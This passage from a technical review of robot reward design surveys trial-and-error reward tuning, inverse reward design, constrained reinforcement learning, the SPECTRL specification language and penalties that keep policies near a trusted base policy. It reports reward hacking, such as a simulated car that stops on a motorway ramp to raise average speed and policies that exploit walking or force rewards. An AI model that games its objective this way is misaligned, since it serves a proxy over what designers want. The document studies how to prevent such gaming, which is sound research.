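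Lu and colleagues tested the finished programs on starting states that the agent had not used for practice. On LIBERO-PRO's tests with moved objects, ASPIRE with Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 77% of attempts across three suites, compared with 25% for π0.5. With Claude Opus 5.5, it averaged 99% over all 80 tasks with changed positions or goals. Success depended heavily on the model, ranging from 15% to 99% across twelve models on one suite with moved objects.

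Unlike π0.5, however, these programs had practised on the changes. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) reports that, for three of the suites, ASPIRE wrote a separate program for each of 30 tasks under each of two kinds of change, 60 in all. Each program could use up to 75 practice attempts, or 4,500 across all 60, before any search over alternative programs. That search added further attempts, but Lu and colleagues do not report how many programs it tried in each round. RAX, the competing system in the same paper, used at most five attempts on the changed layouts and succeeded in 76% of tests with moved objects.

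The separate starting states may not rule out memorisation either. If the moved objects vary in position as little as those in the original LIBERO, a program with fixed coordinates could pass many of the tests, as Allada and colleagues' blind controller did. ASPIRE's programs call perception functions, and its instructions forbid the agent from reading the true positions from the simulator. But a high score on a layout the agent has practised does not show how much the program depends on the camera.

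The suite of longer tasks provides better evidence. The agent received a library of skills from 90 other tasks and could not debug its programs on the new ones. With Claude Opus 4.6, it succeeded in 31% of attempts, compared with about 5% when the library was empty. The library therefore contained something more general than solutions to particular layouts, though 31% is far below the same model's scores with practice on three other suites.

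Programs that pass in simulation can also fail on a real arm. Li and colleagues describe ReSkill, which rebuilds a real task in simulation, develops a program there and then runs it unchanged on the robot. Across eight tasks, its programs succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 real ones. In another study, an agent wrote a program in simulation to plug in a charger. The program failed every real trial because the arm could not grasp the plug. When the agent developed the program on the real arm and could ask for demonstrations, the finished program succeeded in 26 of 30 trials.

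## General methods for objectives that are harder to game

People and coding agents usually design robot rewards by trial and error, training a policy and changing the reward until the behaviour seems right. Researchers have proposed several methods that depend less on the designer getting every number in the reward right. A robot can treat its reward as uncertain, obey limits or formal rules instead of weighing penalties, or stay close to behaviour that people already trust. Only the experiments on limits included physical robots; the rest used simulators and, in one case, a language model.

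### Rewards that fit one algorithm

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92% of 24 surveyed reinforcement learning experts used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that all eight driving projects whose researchers described their design process also used trial and error.

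Booth and colleagues compared reward functions in a small grid world where an agent should stay fed for as many of its 200 steps as possible. Food and water are in different corners. The agent cannot eat while thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. The researchers ranked thousands of these functions by how many steps the trained agents spent fed. Changing the learning algorithm, learning rate or discount factor produced a largely unrelated ranking.

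They then asked 30 experts to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward. Of these, 68% overfitted the reward to their own algorithm or settings, and 53% wrote a reward whose best policy was not the behaviour they wanted. The experts tended to judge each situation by itself, whereas the algorithm adds up rewards over time. Suppose an expert chooses rewards that look sensible individually: 1 for a fed step, 0.5 for a step when the agent is hungry but not thirsty, and −1 when it is both. A trip for food might take six steps from the water, five steps of eating and six steps back hungry and thirsty, which earns 6 × 0.5 + 5 × 1 − 6 × 1 = 2 points in 17 steps. An agent that never eats and stays at the water to drink earns about 6 points in the same time, even if it is thirsty on a tenth of the steps.

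Language models that write rewards go through the same loop faster. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), the paper behind the BIRD comparison, tested 30 variations of the loop and found that only four clearly helped. In the paper's own tests, humanoids scripted to hop backwards or rock in place scored about as high on a benchmark's walking and crawling rewards as the best trained policies.

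### The written reward as evidence

A robot normally treats its reward as the definition of the task. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the robot should instead treat the reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and take into account where the designer tested that reward.

They write the reward of a trajectory $\xi$ as $w^\top\phi(\xi)$, where $\phi(\xi)$ counts features, such as the number of grass squares crossed, and $w$ gives each feature a weight. The designer has true weights $w^*$ in mind but writes proxy weights $\tilde w$ while thinking of a training map $\tilde M$. The method assumes that designers are more likely to write weights that lead to truly good behaviour on that map. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the true weights are $w$:

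$$P(w^*=w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\ \propto\ \frac{e^{\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi}}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average feature count of the behaviour that the proxy produces on the training map, $\beta$ is the designer's reliability, and $P(w)$ is the robot's prior over $w$. The term $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written. Without it, weights that give all behaviour a high reward would seem the most likely.

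Suppose the training map contains only dirt, grass and a target, and the robot later encounters lava. The robot cannot cross lava on the training map under any proxy, so the lava count is zero in $\tilde\phi$ and in every term of $\tilde Z$. The lava weight therefore drops out of the formula, and the robot keeps its initial uncertainty about that weight, whatever value the designer gave it in the proxy.

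The robot then draws several possible weights from this distribution and picks the path with the highest worst-case reward across them. For example, an ordinary step might have a reward of −1 and the target a reward of 10. A shortcut takes three ordinary steps and crosses one square of lava, while a detour takes eight ordinary steps.

| Possible weight of lava | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −3 | 2 |
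| −1 | 6 | 2 |
| +10 | 17 | 2 |
| Average | 6.7 | 2 |
| Worst case | −3 | 2 |

A robot that maximised the average would drive through the lava, so the uncertainty only helps if the robot is also cautious. But a cautious robot would still take the detour if the unfamiliar terrain were gold worth 10 points, and would lose 15 points by doing so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that the robot will need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

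Worst-case planning is also sensitive to which behaviour is scored as zero. If the robot measures every route relative to the shortcut, the shortcut scores 0 under all three weights, while the detour scores 5, −4 and −15. The detour's worst case is now −15, so the robot takes the shortcut and drives into the lava. In an initial comparison, measuring relative to the robot's usual behaviour on the training map worked best, probably because the test maps were so similar to that map.

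The experiments used a grid world in which lava covered 5% of the test maps. A robot using the method entered lava much less often than one that took the reward literally. The method also helped when the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw numbers for each square. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. This hurt the literal robot because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as a target. It hurt inverse reward design because the method inferred the reward from behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, which made it harder to find a matching reward in the raw numbers and to estimate that reward's uncertainty. The method also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and it must solve planning problems during inference, which is slow in complex environments.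 *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method to combine separate rewards that designers write for each training environment.

Booth and colleagues regard their findings as support for inverse reward design, since experts do write rewards that are only a rough guide to the task. But the findings also cast doubt on the method's main assumption, that a written reward works well at least where the designer tested it. Half of the experts wrote rewards whose best policy failed in the grid world they were designing for.

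### Limits instead of penalties

One task in the BIRD comparison is to scratch a patient's itch in simulation. A policy scored well even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The usual fix is to subtract a penalty for force, but a policy can still score well while using too much force if its gains elsewhere outweigh the penalty.

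Suppose a fast gait earns 10 points for speed but knocks the robot's knees on the ground 20 times, while a slower gait earns 6 points and never knocks them. With a penalty of 0.1 per knock, the fast gait still scores higher, 8 points to 6. With a penalty of 0.3, it scores lower, 4 to 6. If the designer later triples the speed reward, the fast gait scores higher again, 24 to 18. A limit of one knock per attempt rules out the fast gait however large the speed reward is.

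Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, train legged robots with limits of this kind. The policy has to maximise its return $J(\pi)$ while keeping each cost $J_{C_k}(\pi)$, such as the rate of unwanted contacts, below a limit $d_k$. In practice the algorithm maximises

$$J(\pi)+\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k}\log\left(d_k-J_{C_k}(\pi)\right),$$

where $t$ sets how sharply the added term acts. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as a cost approaches its limit, so no finite reward can make up for reaching it. An untrained robot breaks most limits, so the algorithm first sets each limit slightly above the robot's current cost and tightens it as the robot improves.

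Earlier walking controllers used up to 14 reward terms, whereas Kim and colleagues used three, along with 11 constraints. They trained seven robots in simulation, from a small four-legged robot to the 135-kilogram humanoid Atlas, and changed only one reward weight and some limits that depend on a robot's size and shape. They also ran the policies on two real four-legged robots, on stairs, slippery slopes and piles of planks. In about 25 minutes of outdoor data from one of them, 0.7% of joint angles, 0.1% of joint speeds and 0.2% of torques were outside their permitted ranges, all below the 2.5% limit.

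Another experiment compared how much work it takes to tune penalties and to set limits. A simulated robot had learned to run forward, but it hit the ground with its body, slipped and did not trot.

| Method | Rounds of tuning | Speed reward | Body contact | Foot slip (m/s) | Gait error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| Weighted penalties | 9 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
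| Limits | 3 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The researchers tried penalty weights from 1 to 10,000. A weight of 10,000 on slipping prevented it but cut the speed reward to 0.78, so they had to lower the weight. However, each limit worked on the first attempt, because an engineer can choose a limit of "0.1 metres per second" without knowing how large the other rewards are. This was a single demonstration by people who favoured limits, so other engineers might not save as much time.

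These limits still allow some bad behaviour. A limit of 2.5% lets the bad event happen up to 2.5% of the time, and a limit on an average allows bad moments if there are enough good ones. Training can also fail to meet a limit. When Kim and colleagues loosened the temporary limits too much, unwanted body motion ended at 0.44, above the limit of 0.35.

### Losing a share of future reward

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, use a simpler method that needs only a few changed lines in a standard algorithm. When the robot breaks a limit, it loses a share $\delta$ of its present and future reward:

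$$\delta=\max_i\ p_i^{\max}\,\text{clip}\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},0,1\right).$$

The excess over limit $i$ is $c_i^+$, the largest excess in recent training is roughly $c_i^{\max}$, and $p_i^{\max}$ is the largest share of future reward the robot can lose in one step for exceeding that limit. The clip function keeps the ratio $c_i^+/c_i^{\max}$ between 0 and 1. With $p_i^{\max}=0.25$, a step that matches the worst recent violation of a torque limit reduces the robot's future reward by a quarter. After ten such steps in a row, less than 6% of the reward from later steps remains.

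Tripling all rewards also triples this loss, so rescaling does not make violations more worthwhile. But a policy can still gain from a violation that removes 25% of the remaining reward if the violation raises that reward by more than a third, since 0.75 × 4/3 = 1. The researchers set $p_i^{\max}$ to 1 for dangerous events such as knee collisions, and raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training for most others. When they set it to 1 for every constraint, the robot learned nothing, because an untrained robot always violates at least one constraint and so never received a useful reward.

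In simulation, the method's policies earned more reward than those from a more complex constrained algorithm and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time, compared with 8%. The researchers then tested the policies on Solo-12, a real four-legged robot, with 40 attempts at each of four obstacles. Motion-capture cameras tracked the robot so that a computer could supply the shape of the ground around it.

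| Version | Obstacles crossed | Time above torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Speed as a reward | 79.4% | 0.5% |
| Speed as a constraint | 90.6% | 1.7% |
| Speed as a reward, style limits always on | 34.4% | 3.7% |

Limits can be badly chosen, just as rewards can. Keeping the torso level looks natural on flat ground but makes it hard to climb stairs, so the better versions dropped the style limits on rough terrain. The version with a speed reward often did not attempt the stairs sideways, so it stayed within its limits but did not get across. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object in *Correlated Proxies* that constraints only move the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing limits and weights. The objection is fair, but the walking experiments suggest that people find limits in physical units easier to choose.

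### Tasks written in a formal language

Some tasks have an order as well as limits. Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, designed a language, SPECTRL, in which a designer can write

$$\text{achieve}\ (\text{reach } q;\ \text{reach } p)\ \text{ensuring}\ (\text{avoid } O \wedge \text{fuel}>0).$$

This might describe a drone that flies to $q$ to take a photograph and returns to its owner at $p$, without hitting the building $O$ or running out of fuel. The semicolon means "and then", and the language also has an "or" for alternative tasks.

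A program turns the formula into a reward. It gives each condition a number that is positive only if the condition holds. For "reach $q$" the number is 1 minus the distance to $q$, and for "avoid $O$" it is the distance to the building. The program takes the smallest number where all conditions must hold, and the largest where one is enough. Suppose the drone comes within 0.2 of $q$ and 0.4 of $p$, passes the building at a distance of 0.5 and has at least 0.1 units of fuel throughout. Its score is 0.1, the smallest of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, and because this is positive the drone has completed the task. If it reaches both places exactly but enters the building, its score is 0 and it has failed. In a weighted sum, the two perfect arrivals might have outweighed the collision.

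The program also builds a task monitor, a small memory that records which stages are complete. The policy needs this because the right direction at a given point depends on whether the drone has already been to $q$. An unfinished flight gets partial credit for the last stage it reached and for how close it came to the next one. This credit does not build up with each step, so circling near $q$ earns nothing extra. Every completed flight ranks above every unfinished one. Jothimurugan and colleagues guarantee that the partial credit, like potential-based shaping, leaves the best policy unchanged, but only for environments without randomness.

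SPECTRL was tested on a simulated point robot that had to visit up to five places in order, and on a cart balancing a pole. On five of the point robot's seven tasks, every training run reached a success rate near 100%, and on the two longest, four out of five runs did. Two competing methods without a task monitor did poorly on the three longest tasks.

The language makes the structure of a task exact, but the designer still has to specify how a computer should check each condition. Such a check is easy to write for a robot's position in a simulator but hard for a folded shirt. The arm that moved the table would also satisfy "achieve box at target" unless the designer had thought to add "ensuring the table stays still".

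### Sudden failures in more capable agents

A faulty reward may do no harm until an agent is good enough to exploit it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated environments and trained policies of different sizes on these rewards. The table gives the number of proxies under which the true reward fell as the networks grew.

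| Environment | Proxies | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Covid-19 restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin dosing | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic task, the policy controls a car that has to merge onto a motorway. The designers want short journeys and use the average speed of all the cars as a proxy. Small networks merged the car, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp permanently. Suppose ten cars drive at 20 metres per second, and all eleven drive at 18 once the car merges. The average speed is 18 if the car merges and (10 × 20 + 0)/11 ≈ 18.2 if it stays on the ramp, so stopping scores higher even though one driver never completes the journey.

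Such a jump is hard to predict, because in tests of a smaller network the car would have merged properly. Finer control of the car also lowered the true reward, as did longer training under one of the Riverraid proxies. In most cases the proxy and the true reward were still positively correlated, so a designer who checked the correlation would have seen no sign of a problem.

The count of five failures depends on what the researchers defined as the true reward. In the insulin task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment. The larger networks made the patient safer at greater expense, which many designers would consider a success.

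Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Guessing would score 50% and a perfect detector 100%. Each of the three detectors they highlight scored below 60% on at least one of five tests. None of the environments contained a robot arm or a walking robot.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues use a trusted base policy to prevent such failures during training. They observe that a designer usually picks a proxy because it works for ordinary behaviour. For example, higher average speed does mean shorter journeys when people drive normally. They therefore call a reward a proxy if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward in the situations that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This is more forgiving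 than Skalse and colleagues' definition, which is violated if the proxy puts even one pair of policies in the wrong order.

Let $G$ be how much more true reward a policy $\pi$ earns than the base policy $\pi_b$, and $\tilde G$ how much more proxy reward it earns. Both gains are in standard deviations of the reward concerned under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$G\ \ge\ \frac{\tilde G-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}.$$

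Nobody can measure $G$. The right side contains the gain in the proxy minus a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour,

$$\chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\pi_b}(s,a)}-1,$$

where $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps counting for less.

Suppose the base policy spends 1% of its time stopped on the ramp, and $r$ is 0.8. If a new policy spends 2% of its time there and otherwise behaves the same, $\chi^2$ is about 0.01, and the proxy has to rise by only 0.06 standard deviations before the formula guarantees a true gain. If the new policy spends half its time there, $\chi^2$ is about 24, and the required rise is nearly 3 standard deviations. If the base policy never stops there but the new one does, $\chi^2$ is infinite, and the formula can't guarantee a true gain however much the proxy rises.

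Training therefore maximises

$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2},\qquad \lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

Here $J(\pi,\tilde R)$ is the policy's return under the proxy $\tilde R$, and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. The base policy has no penalty, so the policy that maximises this objective earns at least as much true reward as the base policy, though possibly no more. The algorithm cannot compute $\chi^2$ directly, so it estimates $\chi^2$ with a second network trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart.

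Developers of language models commonly use a different penalty, which compares only the probabilities of actions. But small differences in action can add up. For example, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time looks similar to the base policy by this measure, but takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The table gives the true reward under each penalty, where higher is better. Traffic and insulin scores are in thousands. In the grid world, a robot waters tomatoes.

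| Training | Traffic | Covid-19 | Insulin | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, usual action penalty | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, $\chi^2$ penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

(For insulin, Laidlaw and colleagues made health the true reward and gave cost more weight in the proxy, the opposite of Pan and colleagues' choice.)

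The $\chi^2$ penalty prevented hacking in all four environments and also improved on the base policy. In a fifth experiment, on a language model, it did slightly better than the usual penalty. However, the researchers tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the highest true reward. A designer who cannot measure the true reward could not choose the strength this way. The formula for $\lambda$ does not solve this, because calculating it requires the correlation with the true reward. Results were fairly good over a range of strengths, so a rough guess might be enough.

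A learned reward model has the same weakness as a hand-written proxy. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows that a model with low error on its own data can still produce a poor policy, mainly because training moves the policy into situations that the data did not cover. Yin and colleagues follow the same reasoning when they advise keeping a robot policy close to the original while fine-tuning it in a world model.

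The method needs a base policy that already behaves acceptably, which a robot could perhaps learn from demonstrations. It also limits good new behaviour as well as bad. In the Covid-19 task, the policy with the $\chi^2$ penalty gained about 1 point over the base policy, while training on the true reward gained almost 10.
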